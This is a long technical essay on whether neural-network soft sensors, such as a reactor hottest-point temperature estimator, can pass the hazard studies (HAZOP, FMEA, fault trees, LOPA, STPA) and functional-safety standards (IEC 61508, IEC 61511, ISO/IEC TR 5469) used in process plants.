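The situation is common in plants. *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling* (Chen, Li and Zio, 2026) points out that process variables are inherently interdependent, and that two closely correlated variables may have no causal link. A bad reading can also be less obvious than 20 °C. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) describes readings that drift or lag behind the process yet look plausible and raise no alarm. Its method checks each reading against independent ones and corrects it before it reaches the model.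 This cut the average error by 80.3% in tests with deliberately corrupted readings and by 30.7% in tests on real data. The check needs a list of which instruments are truly independent, which correlations in the readings alone could not supply. Zong and colleagues obtained the list by having a language model go through the process documents.

Developers of soft sensors often avoid redundant inputs, according to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024). Dropping x₂ would remove the ambiguity, but it would leave only the model x₁, which fails whenever sensor 1 does.

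### Do larger models have the same problem?

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used the term underspecification for the problem that one training procedure can return many models that are equally accurate on held-back data but behave differently in use. One of their experiments closely resembles the thermocouple example. Many genetic variants almost always occur together, so a model that predicts eye pressure from genes can use any one variant from such a group. The researchers built 1,000 models that used different choices of variants. All were about equally accurate on British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds. A model's rank in the British test was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other test (0.135).

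Models that behave identically throughout the original task can still behave differently when the task changes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi, using the same data but different random starting weights. A mathematical check of every state the taxi could reach showed that 82 of them behaved identically and always completed five jobs. The researchers then tested five of these 82 networks on longer shifts. With seven jobs, one network always finished, two never did, and the other two finished with probabilities of 94% and about 18%. This is a toy problem, but few plant models will ever be checked as thoroughly as these networks were.

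Differences can also appear under ordinary conditions. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasting networks whose errors were within 5% of the best. Of 208 networks that forecast Spanish electricity prices, 98 predicted a higher price after 24 hours and 110 a lower one. Across all the datasets, some networks predicted a rise and others a fall at 80% of forecast steps. That figure overstates the typical disagreement because it counts steps where only one network differed from the rest. On average, about 20% of the networks differed from the majority. Prices are also harder to forecast than the temperature of a well-instrumented reactor. But a model that warns of a runaway must predict the direction of change correctly, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that.

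The formula in the thermocouple example, x₁, is easy to read, and an engineer will notice at once that it ignores sensor 2. But to recognise this as a fault, the engineer must already know that thermocouples fail and what the plant should do when their readings disagree. Someone has to write that requirement, because the records don't contain it. Testers can then also apply it to an unreadable network by feeding in 20 °C and 112 °C and checking the output.

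### Is the black-box charge out of date?

In *Demystifying and Debunking ML Part 4*, Stitt, Emerson and Gallen (2026) think people exaggerate the gap between learned models and conventional engineering models. They point out that nobody can look at the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and state the pressure drop across a particular valve. Engineers instead vary the inputs of a model based on these equations and watch how the output responds. They can do the same with a learned model, and can also use tools such as Shapley values to divide a prediction among its inputs. Stitt and colleagues therefore call the belief that nobody can tell why a model made a prediction "largely outdated".

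They are right that having the equations is different from being able to predict the results. Their method also passes the thermocouple test. Raising x₁ by one degree while holding x₂ fixed changes the three estimates by 1, 0 and 0.5 degrees, which shows how the estimates differ.

But the equations of fluid flow rest on conservation of mass and momentum, which also hold in states that nobody has recorded, whereas nothing guarantees that a network's weights will give correct predictions in such states. Stitt and colleagues themselves warn that a response measured at one operating point may not hold at another, and they report repeatedly seeing models reach correct answers through "faulty reasoning". In one of their examples, a model of reactor activity relied heavily on an impurity that was both an ingredient and a by-product. Three explanation methods all rated the impurity as important,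 but none could show whether it sped up the reaction or the reaction produced it. Engineers would need to know which before trying to control the reaction by removing the impurity.

### Are operators and ordinary software opaque too?

In its guidance, HSE credits a trained operator with responding correctly to an alarm nine times in ten, even though no one can inspect the operator's brain. This is a good argument against requiring every part of a safety system to be readable. We trust people because of their training, supervision and record of performance, and we could in principle place some trust in a model for similar reasons.

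However, operators get little credit. One failure in ten is far too many for the example's SIL 2 shutdown. Operators also bring knowledge from outside the plant's records. Someone who sees 20 °C beside 112 °C on a hot vessel is likely to suspect a broken sensor, while a network has no built-in reason to. Identical networks on ten reactors also share every fault, while two operators may make different mistakes. But a model's consistency can be useful in monotonous work, where people's attention lapses. Adelard suggests that a model could check an operator's decisions there, with the operator still deciding when the two disagree.

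Conventional software is a closer comparison. A large control program may contain hundreds of thousands of lines that no single person understands. But its developers can divide it into modules with separate requirements, trace a failure to a particular line and correct it. Because they can follow the program's logic, they can also test it at its limits and infer how it behaves in between. Adelard argues that this inference often fails for learned models, whose errors can occur far from any expected limit.

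Old programs that have lost their documentation and been patched for years can be harder to analyse than a small network. Engineers can often reconstruct such a program's design from its code, though this takes time and money. The estimator's 1,505 numbers have no earlier design to recover. Both the old program and the estimator would be hard to accept in a new SIL 2 function without much more evidence.

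## What goes wrong when a hazard study meets a learned model?

A hazard team studying a piece of equipment needs to know what could make it go wrong, how large the error would be and in which direction, how often it would happen, and what else would fail at the same time. For a valve, the team gets these answers from experience, maintenance records and published failure rates. For the hottest-point estimator, the team can get some answers from the plant and the training data, but almost none from the network's 1,505 numbers.

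### A HAZOP row for the estimate

Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP in the 1960s, according to *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a literature review. If the team applies the guide word "less" to the estimated temperature, the deviation is an estimate below the true temperature of the hottest point. The team would write a similar row for an ordinary thermometer.

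| | Thermometer | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of a low value | Loose fitting, wiring fault, ageing | Wrong reading from any of twelve instruments; plant state unlike the training data; unnoticed fault in the weights |
| Size of the error | Roughly known for each cause | Depends on all twelve readings at once |
| Consequence | Late alarm or shutdown | Late shutdown, or too little cooling if the network controls the valve |
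| Safeguard | Comparison with a second thermometer | Comparison with the vessel thermometers, which are also inputs to the network |

The team can investigate wrong instrument readings by feeding a failed reading into the network for each of the twelve inputs in turn and recording the estimate. But 66 pairs of inputs could fail together, and the result for each pair may differ from one plant state to the next. The other two causes could be listed for any neural network, so the team can't use them to determine whether this one goes wrong when the stirrer slows or the feed is cold, or whether it goes wrong at all.

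How serious the row is depends on the size of the error. If the estimate triggers the shutdown and is 6 °C too low, the feed valve closes at 116 °C instead of 110 °C. The reactor then produces about 12 times as much heat as at 80 °C, rather than 8 times, by the rule of thumb that heat production doubles every 10 °C. If the network controls the cooling, a constant error of 6 °C only holds the hottest point at 86 °C. An estimate that stays near 80 °C while the reactor heats up is much worse, because the cooling valve never opens further. The average error isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

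Comparing the estimate with the vessel thermometers is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. If a loose thermometer lowers the estimate, the estimate and the thermometer reading agree, so nobody gets a warning.

The direction of an error is easier to deal with, since the team knows that a low estimate is the dangerous one. Japan's *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) separate missed dangers from false alarms and set a required level for each. They also let a plant replace a full SIL assessment with a simpler one if, for example, its HAZOP has found that the learned model neither causes nor contributes to a dangerous scenario. This relies heavily on the HAZOP, and a team that can't work out how a network might err may find no dangerous scenario for that reason.

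A cautious team could follow *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, and treat the model as an unreliable component that may err for unknown reasons at unknown times. In the HAZOP, the team would then assume that the estimate could take any value at any moment. This assumption lets the team complete the row without understanding the network, but the team then can't count the network as a safeguard.

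### New guide words

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts HAZOP and three other traditional methods to AI. HSE funded the work, but it doesn't necessarily reflect HSE policy. The case study is a small driverless vehicle that carries parts between machines in a factory, not a chemical plant. It navigates by cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser.

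The adapted HAZOP has new guide words. Under "Misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a shiny floor for open space. Under "Overconfidence", it attempts a risky manoeuvre because its confidence in its clearance from an obstacle is too high. Under "Drift", its performance declines as the factory changes or the equipment ages. "Bias Amplification" and "Generalisation Failure" cover failures involving objects that the training data represented poorly or not at all.

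"Drift" would be the most useful of these for the reactor. Process engineers know that deposits build up on the jacket wall and that raw materials change, and either could alter the relationship between the twelve readings and the hottest point. The word prompts them to list changes they already understand. "Misinterpretation" helps less. It might lead someone to ask whether the network could mistake a failing stirrer for normal operation, which is a good question, but the HAZOP can't answer it without someone testing the network under those conditions.

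The traditional guide words also cover every way a flow can deviate, since it can only be absent, too high, too low or in the wrong direction. They do nearly as well for the estimate, which can be missing, too high, too low or late. But the new words name types of error that people have already seen in AI systems, and nobody can show that the list is complete. Molloy (2022), who adapted HAZOP for the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, at least gives reasons for choosing particular guide words, which makes the choice easier to challenge.

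A completed HAZOP row can also go out of date quickly. Plants normally repeat a HAZOP only periodically, but retraining changes most of a network's weights, so an error engineers measured in one version may be larger in the next. Chambers recommends drift detection and reassessment throughout the system's life, and warns that reviews at fixed intervals or after set triggers can miss some risks that change over time.

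### Can a HAZOP go inside the network?

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that divides a system into three levels and applies HAZOP to each. The system level contains the users, hardware and data links. The lifecycle level covers the model's development, including data collection, labelling, training settings and deployment. The inner level consists of the network's layers. The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock.

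Some traditional guide words get new meanings. "Less" means too little data, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add words such as "wrong", "invalid" and "perturbed". "Perturbed" means that an attacker has altered the data.

In the reactor example, working at the lifecycle level could help the team find a real hazard particular to this network. Combining "part of" with "data collection" might lead them to notice that the training data contain no records with the stirrer stopped. Anyone with access to the data can check this, and the gap identifies a plant state that needs testing. The team would have found the hazard in the data, not in the weights.

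The inner level is much less informative. HILLS treats each layer of a small network as a separate item, so the estimator would have three items. In the underwater example, one row lists too few layers as the cause of imprecise results and recommends adding more. Another lists unsuitable training settings as the cause of wrong results and suggests using explanation methods to locate the problem. Both recommendations are general advice about building networks. For the estimator, combining "wrong" with "second layer" would give "wrong estimate" but would not identify any set of twelve readings that produces one.

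To connect the levels, Qi and colleagues sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Their probabilities are only illustrative, and they call using such a diagram in practice an open challenge. They also let a team skip the inner level if measures at the higher levels deal with every hazard the team has found. For the reactor, I expect that skipping it would lose little.

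### A failure modes table

Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a component instead of a deviation. The team lists the ways the component can fail, with the causes and effects of each. In the version Chambers adapts, the team also scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. For the factory vehicle, failure to interpret the surroundings correctly gets 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, the highest of four results. The lowest is 160, for an attack on the sensor data.

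For the reactor, the team could reasonably give "estimate too low" a severity of 9 and a detection score of 8, but it has no basis for the occurrence score. Changing that score from 2 to 8 would move the failure from the bottom of Chambers' table, at 144, to the top, at 576, so the method's ranking would depend mostly on a guess.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on the functional-safety standard for cars, argues that learned models pose no special problem for hazard analysis. Their faults may be unusual, such as a bad training set, but they all lead to an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures take that form too, so the existing analysis should apply. This is right about effects, since a reactor responds the same way to a low estimate whether a programming error or a bad training set caused it. The comparison is less convincing for the table's columns on causes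 and controls. A reviewer who suspects an error in a program can read the relevant lines, but can't do the same with an opaque model.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) proposes using a model's insufficiencies as the failure modes, and adds a backward analysis that starts from failures found during validation. The backward analysis has the advantage of working from a real input and a real wrong output, but it can't begin until testing has found a failure.

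### A fault tree

A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes. An "and" gate means several things must all happen, while an "or" gate means any one is enough. In the example, the vessel bursts if cooling fails, the operator misses the alarm, the shutdown fails and the relief valve doesn't relieve the pressure. The shutdown fails if its sensor, logic or valve fails. Engineers can break "valve fails" down further into a seized stem or a broken spring, for which they have failure rates.

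If the network triggers the shutdown, "estimate too low" becomes another entry under the "or" gate, with little to put below it. In a medical example, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes the machine-learning branch as "fairly simple": a patient gets the wrong treatment if the model is wrong and the physicians don't notice. Chambers' tree for the factory vehicle goes deeper, with entries such as "algorithmic blind spots". Insufficient or biased training data appears twice in the tree, which usefully shows that one weakness can cause several failures. But an engineer can't look up a failure rate for "algorithmic blind spots".

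A hazard study can derive a limit on how often a model may fail from the safety requirements of the whole system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a network that warns pilots about "no entry" signs on the ground at airports. An existing fault tree allows missed signs to cause at most 0.0004 failures per flight. Because an average flight passes two signs, Pai halves this to 0.0002 per sign. This gives the developers a target, but they still need to find out how often the network misses a sign.

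Pai also explains what a failure probability can mean for a model that always gives the same output for the same input. It is the combined probability of all the inputs on which the model is wrong:

failure probability = sum of P(x) over every input x that gives a wrong output.

P(x) describes the plant, so the same network can have different failure probabilities under different conditions of use. Suppose the estimator reads dangerously low whenever the stirrer has failed, and is accurate otherwise. If the stirrer is out of action for one minute in 10,000, the failure probability over all operating time is 0.0001. But the shutdown only matters when the reactor overheats. If a failed stirrer causes one in five of those events, the estimate is wrong in 20% of them, and the failure probability is 0.2. The example shutdown needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 or lower. An engineer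 who took the first figure from the operating records would underestimate the network's failure probability during overheating by a factor of 2,000.

### What else fails at the same time?

A safeguard in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) must be independent of the event that starts the accident and, as the consultancy Primatech points out, of that event's consequences. This is difficult for the estimator because loss of cooling puts the reactor into a state that rarely occurs in the training data, making the estimate less trustworthy when a shutdown is needed. The estimator also uses twelve instruments, so it can share a fault with any other layer that relies on one of them.

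The problem is worse if the plant uses the same estimate for control and shutdown. Suppose a low estimate closes the cooling valve about once in ten years, roughly the best rate that HSE's guidance lets a plant claim for an ordinary control system. The same low estimate prevents the shutdown, whose PFD in this scenario is therefore 1. If the alarm has its own thermometer, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

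0.1 per year × 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year,

where the other two factors are the operator and the relief valve. This is the same as having no shutdown at all, and a hundred times the tolerable frequency.

Chambers' LOPA for the factory vehicle shows how easily such dependence can disappear in the arithmetic. The scenario starts with a navigation error due to drift, with an assumed frequency of once in ten years. Four layers could prevent a collision: anomaly-detection software that stops the vehicle (PFD 0.1), a person who can take over remotely (0.1), a second AI system that avoids collisions using LiDAR (0.01), and a hard-wired emergency stop button (0.1). The target is at most 0.00001 collisions a year, and the worksheet's result is ten times better:

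0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per year.

Next to the anomaly detector, Chambers notes a possible common failure if the detector and the main model learned from similar data. But the detector still gets its full credit. Let d be the probability that it fails when the main model has already made an error, and q the probability that the LiDAR system fails when both of the others have. With the remaining figures unchanged, the formula becomes

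collision frequency = 0.1 × d × 0.1 × q × 0.1 = 0.001 × d × q per year.

To meet the target, d × q must be no more than 0.01.

| Assumption | d | q | Collisions per year | Compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers are independent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | One tenth |
| The detector always fails with the main model | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | Equal |
| The LiDAR system also fails half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 50 times |

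A value of one half for q is pessimistic. The LiDAR system has a different sensor and algorithm, which Chambers expects to reduce common failures. But once the detector is useless there is no margin left, and even a value of 0.02 would miss the target. The two human layers may not be independent either. However the stop button is wired, both it and the remote override require someone to notice the problem and react. If the same inattentive person is responsible for both, the last factor in the formula is 1 instead of 0.1, and the frequency in the bottom row rises to 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years.

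Chambers concludes that "independence of protection layers cannot be assumed", which is more cautious than the worksheet. This seems right to me, because d and q are both probabilities of failure given an earlier failure, and testing each system on its own measures neither. To estimate d, developers would have to collect cases in which the main model was wrong and count how many the detector missed.

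Some detectors are likely to have a high d. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that deep networks learn to represent only those aspects of their data that the training task requires. A detector built on such a network may overlook something new if the difference is in an aspect that never varied in training. A plain rule that warns when the stirrer's power draw leaves its recorded range would not have this weakness, but it would catch only that kind of novelty.

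Using different designs helps, but how much is unknown. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests combining different types of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network, or giving each model its own sensors. It also warns that it is hard to show that learned models are independent. For the reactor, separate sensors would probably help more than a second type of model, because two models that rely on the same loose thermometer could both be wrong.

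### Placing the model among the barriers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) describe how AI can affect a plant's barriers against major accidents. They work for Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, which builds these barriers from technical elements (equipment) and operational elements (safety-critical tasks that people carry out). AI can be a technical element, for instance by shutting down equipment. It can also influence another technical element, for example by monitoring its condition, or influence how well people perform a task.

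This makes two of the estimator's uses easy to classify. The network that triggers the shutdown is a technical element and needs its own justified PFD. The network that advises the operator influences an operational element, so its effect should be included in the operator's probability of failure. With the shutdown at a PFD of 0.01, the example reactor just meets its target of one burst vessel in 100,000 years. If misplaced trust in the estimate makes the operator miss two alarms in ten instead of one, the frequency of bursts doubles and the reactor no longer meets the target. A good estimate might instead help the operator miss fewer alarms, especially when many arrive at once.

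The third use fits less well, because a network that controls the cooling can cause an accident, and "cause" is not one of the three roles.

Ringstad and colleagues also list general technical, human and organisational pitfalls of adding AI to a barrier system, including scarce data on abnormal conditions, excessive trust, loss of skills and unclear responsibility. These are categories, like Chambers' guide words, and the framework has no procedure for finding out whether a given network has a dangerous error. Its strength is directing attention to the installation and the people in it, which tests of a model in isolation leave out. Ringstad and colleagues acknowledge that practical tools for applying it still need work.

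### Does systems-theoretic analysis avoid the difficulty?

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The team defines the accidents it wants to prevent, draws the controllers and the equipment they act on, and looks for unsafe control actions. It then works out how each could happen and writes requirements to prevent it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that STPA suits AI better than traditional methods, which have worked best when engineers could trace a failure to a broken component. A system that includes AI can cause harm while every part behaves as intended.

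For the network that controls the reactor's cooling, the team would consider four types of unsafe action: failing to open the valve as the reactor heats up, closing it while the reactor is hot, opening it too late, and closing it again too soon. The team can do this without knowing the network's weights. It can also write a requirement, for example that the valve must stay fully open whenever any vessel thermometer reads above 90 °C. A few lines of conventional code can enforce that rule, whatever the network's output. This makes the rule more useful than a long list of possible errors in the model, although a HAZOP team might well arrive at the same rule. The rule still doesn't cover a hot spot that no thermometer can detect, and the network was used in order to deal with such hot spots.

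The team again has difficulty when it asks why the network would close the valve on a hot reactor. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with learned components, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. All 31 treated the learned component as a single block, and 29 looked only at operation, leaving out development.

Qi and colleagues therefore extended the method to the development process and the layers of the network. They tried the extension, DeepSTPA, on a car's emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. In the development process, they identified an incomplete reward formula as a possible cause of unsafe braking. An engineer can check for this by reading the formula, and could do the same for a network trained to control the reactor's cooling. Inside the network, the possible causes included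 poor generalisation and a gap between estimated and actual rewards, and the remedies included more varied training data. As with the inner level of HILLS, these causes and remedies would apply to almost any network of that type.

Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as "partial", but they also rate DeepSTPA as more difficult and time-consuming. A stronger test than their own ratings would be to plant known errors in several networks and see whether teams using each method found them.

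The effort this kind of analysis takes matters because few developers of learned models do it at all. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on highly experienced specialists, and proposes letting language models do part of a modified STPA while people check the critical steps. That could make it quicker to list unsafe actions for the cooling valve, but engineers would still have to run the network to find out which of them it would take, and in which plant states.

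## Why do functional-safety standards resist learned models?

If the hottest-point estimator triggered the reactor's shutdown, it would be software in a SIL 2 safety function, and its developers would have to satisfy IEC 61508 or IEC 61511. Both standards prescribe how people specify, write, check and change the software, rather than basing its SIL on a measured rate of wrong answers. Many of the prescribed techniques involve examining a programmer's reasoning, but no programmer chose the estimator's 1,505 weights and biases.

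### How the standards certify software

*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) describes how engineers' focus moved from random to systematic failures as software took over safety functions. The standards therefore set rules for how the work is done. Lundteigen explains that these rules aim to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL.

Development follows a V-shaped sequence. On the way down, developers turn requirements into a design and then code. On the way up, they test the modules, then combinations of modules, then the complete software, and compare the results with the specifications. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the requirement to trip a reactor on high pressure is linked to a particular transmitter, input channel, output channel and valve. An assessor can follow these links in either direction, which the standards call traceability.

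Tables in IEC 61508 grade each technique for each safety integrity level (SIL). Developers who leave out a "highly recommended" technique must explain why, and those who use a "not recommended" one should justify it. For example, the standard makes no recommendation about systematic checks on error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 1 and 2, but highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4.

Manufacturers of safety equipment mostly follow IEC 61508. IEC 61511 is for plant owners and the firms that build their systems, who usually configure equipment that is already certified. IEC 61511 requires an independent assessment before start-up and more during operation. In these assessments, assessors spot-check documents and interview staff.

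Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, believe that the standards rule out software requirements that a program meets only with some probability. A valve's designer may state that it fails once in 200 demands, but by their reading, a neural network's developers may not specify an estimate that is accurate in 199 out of 200 dangerous states. IEC 61508 does list probabilistic testing, but only as one of many techniques.

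A SIL 2 function as a whole may fail up to once in 100 demands, but the calculation behind that allowance assumes random hardware failures. A network's errors are systematic, and TR 5469 describes extending the statistical treatment to such errors as relatively novel.

### Which techniques can a network satisfy?

The code that runs a network poses little difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's identical edition of TR 5469, goes through the technique tables in the software part of IEC 61508. It separates elements that are the same in every application, such as the routines that multiply and add, from those specific to one application, above all the trained model. Ordinary techniques work for the routines. For the estimator's weights and biases, the position is roughly as follows.

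| Technique | Can the estimator satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Written safety requirements | Yes, for the estimate as a whole |
| Tracing requirements through design to code | No |
| Modular design | In form only |
| Restricted language and coding rules | In form only |
| Certified tools | Yes for running the network, with difficulty for training it |
| Review and walk-through | No |
| Structural coverage testing | In form only |
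| Boundary-value testing | In form only |
| Functional testing and guaranteed response time | Yes |
| Analysing the impact of a change | No |
| Version control, records and independent assessment | Yes |

**Requirements and traceability.** The estimator's requirement is easier to specify than those of most networks: "Never more than 3 °C below the true temperature." TR 5469 uses pedestrian detection as its hard case because nobody can list every form a pedestrian might take, including a person in a wheelchair. However, the estimator's requirement can't be traced to a specific part of the network, because no group of weights implements it.

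TR 5469 lists tracing from requirements to software design as applicable to AI in its tables. In an earlier clause, it states that training data replace the specification, which makes individual behaviours hard to trace. These statements are consistent only because the tables are meant for AI that engineers can already develop under existing standards, so using those rows for an opaque network would be a misuse.

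**Modular design.** IEC 61508 limits the size of modules. TR 5469 suggests measuring a network's size by its units, connections or layers instead of lines of code, and the estimator would pass any reasonable limit. But engineers divide a program into modules so that they can specify and test each one separately, and neither of the estimator's two hidden layers has a separate function. Safeguards are also harder to test one at a time. Developers of ordinary safety software can usually test the protection against each hazard on its own, whereas training examples added to deal with a stopped stirrer can also change the estimates for cold feed.

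**Language and tools.** The coding rules discourage features that are hard to verify, such as pointers, recursion and unconditional jumps. The estimator needs none of them, because it consists of 1,440 multiplications, the accompanying additions and 64 comparisons with zero. A programmer could even write it without loops, as the manufacturer ABB requires for text-based programs in its safety controllers. The program would follow the rules better than many conventional programs do, but it would still be unreadable.

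The training software is harder to certify because developers typically use general commercial or open-source packages. A bug in one of these packages could distort the weights without leaving a visible trace in the finished code.

**Review.** Reviewers can check the arithmetic routines and the training data. They can't tell whether a weight of 0.37 ought to be 0.38.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. The standard lists four degrees: every entry point, every statement, every branch, and every condition shown to affect a decision on its own. A single test of the estimator executes every multiplication, so it achieves complete statement coverage. Full branch coverage requires each of the 64 units to switch on in one test and off in another, which might take a few dozen tests. But the first layer alone can divide the possible readings into about 460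 million regions, and those tests would reach at most a few dozen of them.

Test coverage is more informative for a written program than for a learned model, because a branch in a written program usually corresponds to a case in the specification, so testing the branches also tests the cases. TR 5469 points out that most models learned from data lack this correspondence, which makes many established test methods inefficient or even useless.

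**Boundary values.** Testers divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then try values from each group and on either side of the boundaries. TR 5469 marks this method as applicable to AI, while Morikawa and Matsubara hold that it can't be applied to machine learning. Testers could divide reactor states into those below and above 110 °C and run the tests on a learned model. The tests are worth running, but each one is evidence mainly about the inputs it tries, unlike a test of the one-line shutdown rule.

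**Functional testing and timing.** Anyone can test the network by feeding it readings and comparing its estimate with a known temperature. Its response time is also easy to guarantee, since it performs nearly the same operations every time. TR 5469 rejects stateless design, in which software keeps no memory of earlier inputs, as inappropriate for AI. This is arguably too pessimistic, since the estimator's output depends only on the current twelve readings.

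After a modification, developers are supposed to identify which modules it affects and verify those again. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that this is impossible at any fine level of detail for a retrained model, so developers have to revalidate the whole system. The standard allows this, but it means repeating every test after even the smallest correction.

*Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper from INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, argues that the standard's general concepts hinder both developers and assessors, and that its framework is unsuitable for algorithms as complex as machine-learning ones can be. The remedies it proposes point to three obstacles.

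- **The life cycle.** INERIS suggests a new one. The existing sequence runs from specification to code and has no natural place for collecting data and training.
- **Opacity.** INERIS proposes a minimum level of transparency and explainability, without which assessors have little to examine.
- **Robustness.** INERIS wants developers to demonstrate it through formal verification, testing and new metrics. Structural coverage doesn't measure whether a small change in the readings could cause a large change in the estimate.

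TR 5469 is more conservative on the first of these, and describes starting from the traditional life cycle and adapting it as reasonable. This might be enough for the reactor, because the hazard study, safety requirements and final validation would stay where they are in the life cycle and only the steps between them would change. Neither approach would give reviewers a detailed design to read.

### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

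Lundteigen writes that the current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, "does not permit" AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, reports that the software part of the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The post presents this as guidance on AI in general.

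The entry is narrower than that, since its full title, as reproduced in TR 5469, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". It appears in a table of software architecture techniques, alongside other ways of coping with faults, such as error-detecting codes and retrying a failed operation. Morikawa and Matsubara also read the entry as concerning fault correction. They attribute its poor grade to dynamic reconfiguration, in which the system changes its own structure while running, although that technique has a separate row.

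Read literally, the entry covers AI that corrects faults. That might include a model that replaces suspicious sensor readings with corrected ones, but it does not include the hottest-point estimator, which measures a temperature.

Developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they can justify it. Analog Devices quotes a more favourable passage from the guidance part of the standard, according to which AI may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system". The FL4000H flame detector is further evidence against a general ban, since it contains a neural network and its certificate covers the software part of IEC 61508.

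The narrow reading doesn't help the estimator much, because all the other software requirements still apply. Lundteigen thinks AI is incompatible with the standard because of the properties that the standard's techniques are meant to achieve: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A small network with fixed weights is fairly predictable, in the limited sense that it always gives the same answer to the same readings, but it does badly on simplicity despite its size, because nobody can follow what it does.

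### What does IEC 61511 say?

The process-industry standard is more direct. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, an article from the process-safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes a requirement that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". The requirement applies to general-purpose programmable controllers that a plant configures for safety in a limited language, in which engineers mostly connect ready-made functions. If engineers at the example plant programmed the network into such a controller, they would break this requirement even if they fixed the weights, because that would rule out only dynamic reconfiguration.

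Engineers can't avoid the problem by choosing a device with a more flexible programming language because, as Kenexis explains in its podcast, the standard accepts such devices for safety use only if they are certified. A manufacturer could still put a network inside an instrument and seek certification under IEC 61508, as the maker of the flame detector did. In practice, IEC 61511 leaves the decision about learned models to manufacturers and certifiers rather than the plant's own engineers. This has some merit, since a certifier can examine a network's training data more thoroughly than most plants could. But a network for one particular reactor has only one customer, which makes certification expensive.

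Kenexis traces the exclusion back to the 1996 version of ISA 84, an American standard for safety systems. It gives the usual reasons, that nobody produces AI systematically and that people can't understand how it reaches its decisions. At that time, AI often meant symbolic methods, such as programs that reason from written rules. Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that these methods dominated much of the field's early history and that ordinary verification works for most of them. Neural networks have since largely replaced them. An exclusion of "AI" may therefore cover some readable programs as well as opaque ones, and a developer who calls a network "advanced signal processing" might not notice that the exclusion applies.

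### TR 5469 sorts AI by use and by technology

TR 5469 is an attempt to replace this blanket treatment with a more detailed one. It is purely informative, so it contains no requirements and nobody can certify a product against it. Ladkin warns that courts nevertheless take such documents as a guide to accepted professional practice.

The scheme has two scales. The first, the usage level, depends on what the AI does. The reactor examples in the table are illustrative.

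| Level | Role of the AI | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | The network triggers the shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network checks the shutdown's thermometers for faults |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, B2 if not | A network helps engineers choose the shutdown temperature |
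| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The network controls the cooling or advises the operator |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on an isolated computer predicts product quality |

The second scale is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review entirely under existing standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer chose or later verified. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. No such methods are known for Class III.

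Existing standards suffice for Class I at every level. Class II needs extra requirements at every level except D. Class III is acceptable only at level D, where separation keeps the model from doing harm. At levels A1 to C, the model must finish learning before anyone uses it.

The shutdown network clearly belongs at A1. The cooling network fits level C, because TR 5469 gives AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as an example of that level, and a low estimate that closes the cooling valve raises that rate. The advisory network also belongs at level C, since an operator who trusts a wrong estimate may leave the shutdown system to deal with an overheating reactor.

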